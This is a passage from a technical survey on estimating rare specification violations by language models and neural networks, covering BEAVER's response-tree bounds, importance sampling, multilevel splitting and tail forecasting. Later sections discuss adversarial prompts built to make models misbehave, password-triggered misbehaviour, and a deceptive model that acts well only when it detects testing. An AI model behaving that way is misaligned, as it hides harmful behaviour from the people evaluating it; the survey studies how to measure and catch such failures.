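The program reuses the same samples at every later step, so their errors are not independent. Proving that these errors stay small is the difficult part of the analysis. In 2019, Marcelo Arenas and colleagues presented the first algorithm with a proven guarantee and polynomial running time.

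*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) uses this kind of counting to make language models write text that satisfies a constraint. As in Pachet and Roy's example, choosing each token correctly requires knowing the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. Sun and Meel calculate this with a simpler model, a hidden Markov model trained on text from the language model. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states are not visible and which emits one token at each step. For each possible next token, their program, NFA-LM, estimates how likely the hidden Markov model is to complete the text in a way that satisfies the constraint. It then multiplies the language model's probability for that token by this estimate.

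They tested it on 500 constraints that have short nondeterministic automata but can need exponentially larger deterministic ones. For example, if the k-th token from the end must be a keyword, the deterministic automaton has to remember which of the last k tokens were keywords. The table gives results for the small model Gemma-4-E2B, with a limit of 256 seconds per text. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the quality of the texts that satisfied their constraints.

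| Method | Constraints satisfied | Average time | Quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 227 of 500 | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | 500 of 500 | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 217 of 500 | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 500 of 500 | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

XGrammar only blocks tokens that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, which can result in awkward text. In one case the model repeated the word "end" dozens of times before it satisfied the constraint. Ctrl-G also uses a hidden Markov model but needs a deterministic automaton, so it often ran out of time or memory. Its quality score covers only the 217 texts it completed, so it isn't directly comparable with NFA-LM's.

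With probability at least 1 − δ, NFA-LM's estimates are within a factor 1 ± ε of the hidden Markov model's true probabilities. Sun and Meel set both ε and δ to 0.1. In the 232 cases where they could compute the exact values, the largest error was 0.3%. For a whole text of n tokens, they guarantee only that the intended and actual probabilities of any event differ by at most nε. With 64 tokens and ε = 0.1, this limit is 6.4, which is no restriction because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

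The guarantee also doesn't cover the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model. The largest hidden Markov model in these tests had 128 states, so it could not imitate Pachet and Roy's model, which checks a long formula before it stops. NFA-LM can therefore help a language model satisfy a constraint, but it doesn't reliably measure how often the model would satisfy it unaided.

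Sun and Meel's method does not extend to rules with unlimited nesting, such as matching brackets, because these require a grammar instead of an automaton. A polynomial-time approximation exists for grammars, but the best proven bound on its running time grows with the 57th power of the text's length, a factor of about 10^103 for a text of 64 tokens.

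## Exhaustive search that yields guaranteed bounds

Estimates from sampling or hashing have a small chance of being badly wrong. Exhaustive search instead gives an interval that is certain to contain the true fraction, although the interval may be wide. The search divides the possible behaviours into groups and tries to prove, for each group, that all its members comply or that all of them violate the specification. If the compliant groups have total probability g and the violating groups have total probability b, then

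g ≤ p ≤ 1 − b.

The width of this interval, 1 − g − b, is the total probability of the unsettled groups. Splitting these groups further can only narrow the interval, so the interval is valid whenever the search stops.

For F, we first split the eight assignments by the value of x1. Both halves contain satisfying and violating assignments, so the interval is still 0 to 1. When x1 = 0, F holds exactly when x2 = 1, so splitting this half by x2 gives one group that satisfies F and one that violates it, which narrows the interval to between 1/4 and 3/4. When x1 = 1, F holds exactly when x3 = 1, so splitting the other half by x3 gives exactly 1/2. The search ends with four groups instead of eight separate assignments.

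### Splitting the inputs of a small network

Marzari and colleagues developed an exact algorithm of this kind, in addition to the approximate method CountingProVe. For each region of the input space, the algorithm uses an ordinary yes-or-no verifier to check whether the region contains a violating input and whether it contains a compliant one. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and checks each half in the same way. Otherwise, all inputs in the region are of one type, and the algorithm adds the region's size to the total for that type.

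On their toy network with two inputs, the verifier finds a violation in the full square, such as the input (1, 0), where the output is −5 but should be at least zero. It also finds a compliant input, so the algorithm splits the square. Once each piece contains only violating or only compliant inputs, adding up the violating pieces gives 8,951 grid points, or 87.7% of the total.

The algorithm has to keep splitting every region that contains part of the boundary between compliant and violating inputs. On a grid with 100 steps per side, a sloping boundary crosses on the order of 100 cells with two input variables and 100^4, or 100 million, with five. Each call to the verifier requires solving an NP-complete problem.

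In the worst case, splitting saves no work. Suppose a network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it complies exactly when an odd number of them are 1. No region is uniform until the algorithm has fixed every input, so the algorithm makes more than 2^n calls.

### Faster bounds for feedforward networks

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, replaced the verifier with a much cheaper calculation that sometimes leaves a region unsettled. The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which takes a range for each input and computes a range for each unit in turn. For example, the ReLU network for F computes

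y = 2 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x3).

Suppose x1 is between 0.75 and 1, and x3 is between 0 and 0.5. Then x1 − x3 is between 0.25 and 1, so y is at most 1.75 and never reaches 2 in this region. If all three inputs are between 0.5 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of 1.5 to 2 for y. This does not settle whether y reaches 2 everywhere in the region, so the algorithm has to split the region.

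Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are too wide because it treats each occurrence of an input as independent. For x − x, with x between 0 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 1. Boetius and colleagues mainly used CROWN, which bounds the output by linear functions of the inputs, so such terms can cancel.

Their algorithm always works on the unsettled regions with the highest probability. Because every region is a box, its probability is easy to calculate for many distributions, not just the uniform one. Boetius and colleagues proved that the bounds converge to the true fraction if inputs exactly on the boundary have probability zero. The algorithm can therefore eventually answer any threshold question, unless the fraction exactly equals the threshold. The proof doesn't cover the splitting rule that works best in practice, but it covers a variant that performs similarly. The implementation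 ignores rounding errors, so its bounds are not strictly guaranteed.

The table shows how the bounds on the violation rate of requirement 2 tighten for three of the ACAS Xu networks. The exact rates come from a later, parallel program by Marzari and others, which ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
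| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4.9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Guaranteed bounds take much longer to compute than statistical estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 270,000 random inputs would give an interval as narrow as the one-hour result for network 4.3, with 99% confidence. A network with 300 ReLUs can process that many inputs in seconds.

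Boetius and colleagues also compared their algorithm with earlier programs that give guaranteed bounds. On 125 questions about how ACAS Xu reacts to small changes in its inputs, their algorithm took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier program had taken 33 minutes on better hardware. On a set of small fairness problems, the median time fell from 44 seconds to 4.

The number of input variables remains the main obstacle. A new benchmark checks demographic parity between the sexes in networks with ten hidden units that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The algorithm finished within 30 minutes for up to seven input variables, but did not finish within an hour for eight, which allow 2.4 billion inputs. With four variables, even networks with 10,000 units took hardly any longer. But the larger networks were no better at predicting income, so their decision boundaries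 may have been no more complicated.

Splitting by input is impractical for images. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so halving each pixel's range once would give 2^784 boxes. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits by whether the input to a particular ReLU is positive or negative. The resulting regions are no longer boxes, so their exact probabilities are hard to compute, but linear bounds on the network's units also give bounds on these probabilities. Wang and Tsiotras proved that the method is sound and complete for feedforward ReLU networks, and they report that it outperforms earlier methods on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs, including image classifiers.

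### The tree of partial responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies exhaustive search to a language model's possible responses to a single prompt. One run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. The paper's program, also called BEAVER, uses these probabilities to build a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token per branch. The probability of a partial response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

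At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unsettled leaf of the tree. If the response there is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once and adds the possible continuations. If it is complete, an automated checker accepts or rejects it. The lower bound on p is the total probability of the accepted responses, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of the rejected ones. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely continuations but counts their probability as unsettled, so the bounds stay valid.

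Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes a command when asked to list files. The checker rejects any command that contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the name of the password file.

| Forward passes | Latest verdicts | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "ls -la" (0.30) and "ls" (0.18) accepted | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | "echo ~" (0.10) accepted | 0.58 to 1 |
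| 8 | "rm -rf /home" (0.09) rejected | 0.58 to 0.91 |

BEAVER stops here because no unsettled leaf has a probability above the chosen tolerance of 0.08, but the unsettled leaves still have a total probability of 0.33.

In this example, a command that contains "rm" stays unacceptable whatever tokens follow. BEAVER could therefore reject all responses that begin with "rm" or "chmod" at once, which would lower the upper bound to 0.83 and save three forward passes. It cannot accept responses early in the same way, because a response that is harmless so far can still become harmful. Proving that a prompt is risky is therefore often easier than proving that it is safe.

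Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER, by expanding the most probable leaf first, uses the fewest possible forward passes to leave no unsettled response with a probability above the tolerance. Any method of this kind has to expand every partial response above the tolerance. BEAVER expands only these, because adding a token never makes a response more probable.

This order doesn't always give the narrowest interval for a given number of passes. Suppose two partial responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and there is time for one more pass. If the first has a thousand equally likely continuations and the second is certain to end at the next token, expanding the first doesn't narrow the interval, while expanding the second narrows it by 0.3. But BEAVER can't choose on this basis, because it gets the next-token probabilities only by running the model.

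### Which prompts are risky

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- Privacy: the model completes a list of people's email addresses, and the checker rejects any response that contains one of 3,294 addresses from the Enron email archive.
- Secure code: the model continues a program in C or C++, and the checker looks for known insecure patterns.
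- Toxicity: the model continues a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result.

Each task has 300 prompts, each of which combines a request with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. Responses are at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. A prompt counts as risky if p is below 0.9, meaning that more than 10% of responses violate the specification, and as safe otherwise. If the interval for p includes 0.9, the prompt remains unclassified.

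| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Verifying a prompt for secure code or toxicity took about two minutes, but 46% of the secure-code prompts remained unresolved. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average interval width from 0.39 to 0.15 but took 28 times as many forward passes.

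Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws complete responses at random and adds the probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often on toxicity and 1.2 times as often on secure code. On privacy, the two methods certified almost the same number of prompts as risky, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many forward passes.

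The sampling verifier is a weak baseline for anyone who does not need complete certainty. It counts only the probability of the responses it has sampled, whereas a standard statistical estimate uses the share of samples that violate the specification. The budget of 2,500 forward passes allows at least 78 responses of up to 32 tokens. On the toxicity prompts, at least 68% of Gemma's responses violate the specification on average. If 53 of 78 sampled responses are violations, the exact 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is roughly 56% to 78%, far above the 10% limit.

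BEAVER's results can also support claims about a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each task at random from several thousand combinations of requests and system prompts. BEAVER certified 281 of Gemma's toxicity prompts as risky, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 96% for the share of all combinations it would certify as risky. At least 90% of the combinations are therefore risky for Gemma, at that confidence level, but the true share could exceed 96% because some of the prompts BEAVER left undecided may also be risky. The result for each certified prompt is certain, while the estimate for all the combinations is statistical.

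For privacy, the corresponding lower bound is at least 42% for every model. The introduction to *BEAVER* gives this figure for all three tasks, but in the detailed results, the lower bound for Qwen3-4B on toxicity is 14%. All these percentages are for adversarial prompts, not ordinary use.

### A bound from one side

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but only for violations. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt and average the model's internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harmful text. The search favours partial responses that are probable and close to this direction, and adds up the probabilities of those that the checker flags.

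The total is a lower bound on the violation rate. It stays valid even if the direction is useless, because the direction only affects the order of the search.

With a budget of about 1,000 tokens per prompt, ordinary sampling found no violations, while the search found positive lower bounds in nearly every setting. The smallest was 3.6 × 10^−34, for Microsoft's model phi-4 at a sampling temperature of 0.4. The upper bound from sampling in that test was 26%, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two. A lower bound this small has little practical meaning, because softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero. The flagged responses may be more useful, because developers can train the model to avoid them.

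Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models, giving it BEAVER's budget for each prompt.

| Task and model | Certified risky by BEAVER | Certified risky by the method of Nazeri and colleagues | Certified risky by the sampling verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Secure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 | 17 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
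| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 | 8 |

The one-sided method cannot certify a prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on the violation rate. The comparison also favours BEAVER, because proving that a violation rate exceeds 10% requires finding the most probable violations, not rare ones.

### Why long responses defeat the search

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and at each position the most likely token has a probability of 0.9. The most likely response has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Even if each position has only one alternative token, a search must check more than 8 trillion responses to cover half of the total probability.

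With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would complete none of these responses, because the probability of even the most likely beginning falls below the tolerance after 66 tokens. The lower bound on p would stay at 0, and the upper bound would stay at 1 unless the checker could reject partial responses.

Many differently worded responses may be equally acceptable, but BEAVER has to settle each one separately. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For toxicity prompts, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking produced 301 chains that contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER could certify only one of the resulting answers as safe, because a refusal can continue in so many ways.

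Making the model's choices less random shortens the search. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 narrowed the average interval from 0.25 to 0.04. If the model always picks the most likely token, the search has only one response to check. But these results apply only to a model run with the same settings. On toxicity, the number of prompts certified as risky fell from 52 at temperature 1 to 31 when the model always picked the most likely token.

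### What the checker leaves out

BEAVER bounds the probability that the checker accepts a response, and the checker may be wrong. Tightening the bounds does not correct the checker's errors, just as drawing more samples does not correct a biased judge.

For example, the privacy checker rejects a listed address even if the model guessed it from the person's name and the other addresses in the prompt. One of Nazeri and colleagues' checkers flags any response that names Scapy, a general-purpose networking tool, even if the response warns against breaking into networks. For toxicity, the result depends on which Detoxify score counts as toxic. In an earlier experiment, raising this threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts certified as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201, out of 318.

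A checker can also accept text only because the text is incomplete. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at 164 reasoning chains in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted code that passed the security check. BEAVER certified the answers that followed 80 of these chains as risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. The 32-token limit on responses has a similar effect, because the checker never checks an insecure line that would come after the limit.

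Within these limits, anyone with the model's weights can recompute the certificate for a given prompt, checker and set of sampling settings. A few verdicts may still differ, because the software that runs the model does not return exactly the same probabilities each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed.

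## Estimating very rare violations

Exhaustive search is too coarse for violation rates near one in a million, because the responses it leaves unsettled usually have a much larger total probability. Random sampling still works at such rates, but it becomes very expensive. If v is the violation rate, n samples contain nv violations on average, with a standard deviation of about √(nv). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about

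1/√(nv).

Estimating a violation rate to within 10% of its true value requires about 100 observed violations, however rare violations are. Observing that many takes about 100 million samples if the rate is one in a million, and about 100 billion if it is one in a billion. These figures treat the 10% error as one standard deviation, and 95% confidence requires 3.84 times as many samples.

No method that only queries the model can do much better than random sampling. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and the model either complies on all of them or breaks the specification on a single one, chosen at random. Until the tester tries that input, every reply is acceptable and gives no clue about where the violation is. So n different queries find it with probability n/1,000,000, however the tester chooses them. A 50% chance of finding it takes 500,000 queries, compared with about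 693,000 for random sampling with repeats.

Faster methods need something besides the replies, such as the model's token probabilities, its gradients, a score for near misses, or an assumption about how rare events are distributed.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws behaviours from a proposal distribution Q, under which violations are common, and then corrects for the change. If the model produces the behaviour y with probability P(y), a sampled violation counts with the weight

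w(y) = P(y)/Q(y),

and an acceptable behaviour counts as zero. The average result is correct, because the sum of Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) over all violations is the sum of P(y), which is v. This requires Q to give every possible violation a probability above zero.

Suppose an assistant leaks account numbers either by writing them in a reply or by hiding them in a link. The violation rate is the sum of the probabilities of these two kinds of leak, which is 10 in a million.

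| | Leak in the reply | Leak in a link |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model | 0.000002 | 0.000008 |
| Good proposal: probability | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Good proposal: weight | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Bad proposal: probability | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Bad proposal: weight | 0.000004 | 8 |

With the good proposal, about half of the samples are violations and each counts as 0.00002, so the average is 0.00001. A hundred samples give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need 10 million samples to achieve the same error.

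The bad proposal might come from a tester who knows only about leaks in replies. A thousand samples would contain about 500 leaks in replies and almost certainly no leak in a link. The estimate would be about 2 in a million, with an apparent error of only 3%, although the true rate is five times higher. The method is correct on average because about one set of samples in a thousand contains a leak in a link, with weight 8, which raises the estimate to 0.8%, but a tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get the low estimate.

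*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the variance of such estimates. For a violation rate, it is

(1/n) × (Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − v²),

where the sum covers all violations. Under the bad proposal, nearly all of this variance comes from the link, so samples without a link cannot reveal how large the variance is. The variance is zero if Q(y) = P(y)/v for every violation, but constructing this proposal requires knowing v.

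### Proposals for language models

The weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05^100, or about 130.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used altered versions of a model that produce harmful responses more often. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

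They also sampled 10,000 ordinary responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it answered once, choosing the most likely token at each step. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. An automated judge classified the responses. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

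Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the proposal. They adjust a copy of the model's weights to make the event more common, while penalising departures from the original model. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For events involving particular tokens, with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training.

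The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the trained GPT-2 proposal, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 were within 1.2 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 16). This accuracy is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show whether a small change to the model has helped.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare texts without training a proposal. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model rewrite everything after the cut, and accept or reject the result in a way that favours rare values of a chosen score. They used this method to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

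### Reaching violations in stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with several more common ones. It needs a score s that measures how close a behaviour is to a violation, and a series of rising levels L1, L2, ..., LK, the last of which marks an actual violation. Then

v = Pr[s ≥ L1] × Pr[s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1] × ... × Pr[s ≥ LK | s ≥ L(K−1)].

At each stage, the program discards the samples below the next level, copies the others and varies the copies at random while keeping them above that level. If each of six factors is 1/10, v is one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, or 6,000 in total, the relative error would be about √(6 × 9/1,000), or 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million samples for the same accuracy. In practice, copies of the same sample resemble each other, so the error is larger.

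*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) identifies two practical difficulties: estimating the conditional probabilities efficiently and choosing the levels. Adaptive versions choose each level from the current samples, for instance the score reached by the highest-scoring tenth. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies adaptive splitting to image classifiers, where the score can measure how close the classifier's output for a wrong label is to exceeding its output for the right one.

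A good score is harder to find for text. The ideal score is the probability that an unfinished response ends in a violation, but this can be #P-hard to compute, as it is for Pachet and Roy's model. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, this score is v itself. If a model misbehaves only after an exact password, a score based on its visible behaviour may be the same for every other input, in which case splitting cannot use it to get closer to the password.

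*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to judge which partial responses look risky. Suppose a program starts 1,000 responses, each with weight 1/1,000, and after some tokens ten of them look risky. The program replaces these ten with 500 copies and reduces the other 990 to 500. The risky group keeps its total weight of 0.01, so each copy has weight 0.00002. If 5% of the copies end in a violation, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005. Without the copying, the ten risky responses would have produced half a violation on average.

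Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the responses. But if the activations contain no useful signal, most runs may find no violations and return an estimate of zero.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods on a task where they could check the answers. They gave random inputs to small transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often each model would output a particular token next. The models always output their most likely token, so all the randomness was in the input. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal text, Python code and English words, each of which draws the tokens of an input independently.

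To find the true rates, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per estimate. With that many runs, plain sampling would find a target token less than once on average. A token with a rate of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the lowest "true" rates are uncertain by about half.

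Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target token's score, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target token a high score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

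The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs the first part from each input with the second part from every other. This turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The simplest method fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target token's score and the highest score.

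For a true rate v and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton calculated the loss

v/e − ln(v/e) − 1.

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. The table shows the average loss across the eight distributions. The first row shows the best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling.

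| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average, but results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that contain a series of examples and 2.19 on Spanish text, where quadratic logit decomposition did better (1.77). Taking more samples improved quadratic logit decomposition, but its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling, so the method's independence assumption was the main source of error.

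Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find actual examples of the event. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Methods that work from a network's weights, such as cumulant propagation, also avoid searching for examples.

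Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton's adjustment uses true rates, which a tester would not have. They propose a loss that stays finite for estimates of zero, and a version of multilevel splitting that varies the model's activations instead of its inputs. With roughly equal penalties for over- and underestimates, their method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates is much larger, quadratic logit decomposition can do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about missing a catastrophe might choose a different method from one worried about false alarms.

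### Forecasts from a small set of prompts

Importance sampling and splitting deliberately produce failures, which could be dangerous if an agent can act on the outside world. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses instead. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. They use a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

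They convert each e to a score ψ = −ln(−ln e) and assume that, for high scores,

ln Pr[ψ > s] = a·s + b.

Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples, shows that many distributions have tails of approximately this form. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor, 2/3, with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the top prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the top prompt in 100,000.

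The main experiments gave Claude models from 2024 and their base models machine-written prompts about 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 prompts, or 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one occurrence. In most cases they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling full responses. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, with a normal distribution fitted to all the scores as a baseline.

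| Quantity forecast | Straight-line tail | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very poor forecasts accounts for much of the average error. The straight-line method gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. In a smaller experiment with full sampled responses, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

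These tests cover extrapolation by at most about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six, and Jones and colleagues could not check forecasts at that scale.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail on real prompts. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested. The method needs a sample that includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures, as well as a straight tail. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a particularly dangerous kind, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred.

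Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a password game and a simulated grid with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They built both environments to contain rare, risky inputs, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other models.

### Rare violations and deliberate attacks

Such small rates are worth measuring partly because people use these models so often. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. A violation rate of one in a billion would then mean two or three violations daily.

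The other reason is that inputs change between testing and use. Wu and Hilton note that a failure too rare to appear in training may become common when attackers look for it, or when a model that behaves well only in tests detects that it is in use. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test distribution, the violation rate in use is at most c times the rate in tests. If c is a million, guaranteeing a rate below one in a million in use requires a rate below one in a trillion in tests.

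An attacker can make c far larger than that. If each token is equally likely to be any of 50,000, a particular 100-token prompt has a probability of about 10^−470, but an attacker who finds one that works can send it every time. A tiny violation rate under a fixed distribution therefore does not show that attacks are hard to find. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the model or shifts in the kinds of prompts.

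The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team, a group that searches for failures, as the input distribution. The violation rate v is then the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most kv. If 1,000 independent attempts fail, the rule of three shows only that v is below about 0.3%. A better estimate could distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a trillion. A million further attempts would almost certainly produce a violation at the first rate and almost certainly produce none at the second. The estimate applies to an attacker who uses the red team's methods with more resources, but not to one who invents a better method.

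Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to include every input that could occur in use, and counting only behaviour so extreme that a model would never produce it by accident. The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate would then be enough to expose a model that hides harmful intentions, because such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and reveal them, while a harmless model would have none to reveal. But under such a broad distribution, even a deceptive model could show this behaviour at a rate far below 10^−9, the smallest rate at which Wu and Hilton or Yang and colleagues could check their estimates.

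## Estimating from a network's weights without sampling

Importance sampling and splitting need the model to produce violations or near misses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to calculate how often violations occur from the network's weights instead. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how much computation this could avoid. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Seeing one would take about 10^18 samples, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly and multiply them.

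The saving in samples depends on the three conditions being independent. If a situation with a probability of one in a billion triggered all three, the probability of a catastrophe would be about a billion times the product of their separate probabilities, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not include that situation. ARC therefore wants to work out from the network's structure which conditions are independent. The resulting explanation might be as long as the list of weights, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. An algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate.

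### The matching sampling principle

ARC measures its methods against random sampling. The average of 1/ε² random outputs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single output. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle states that for every type of network M there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that

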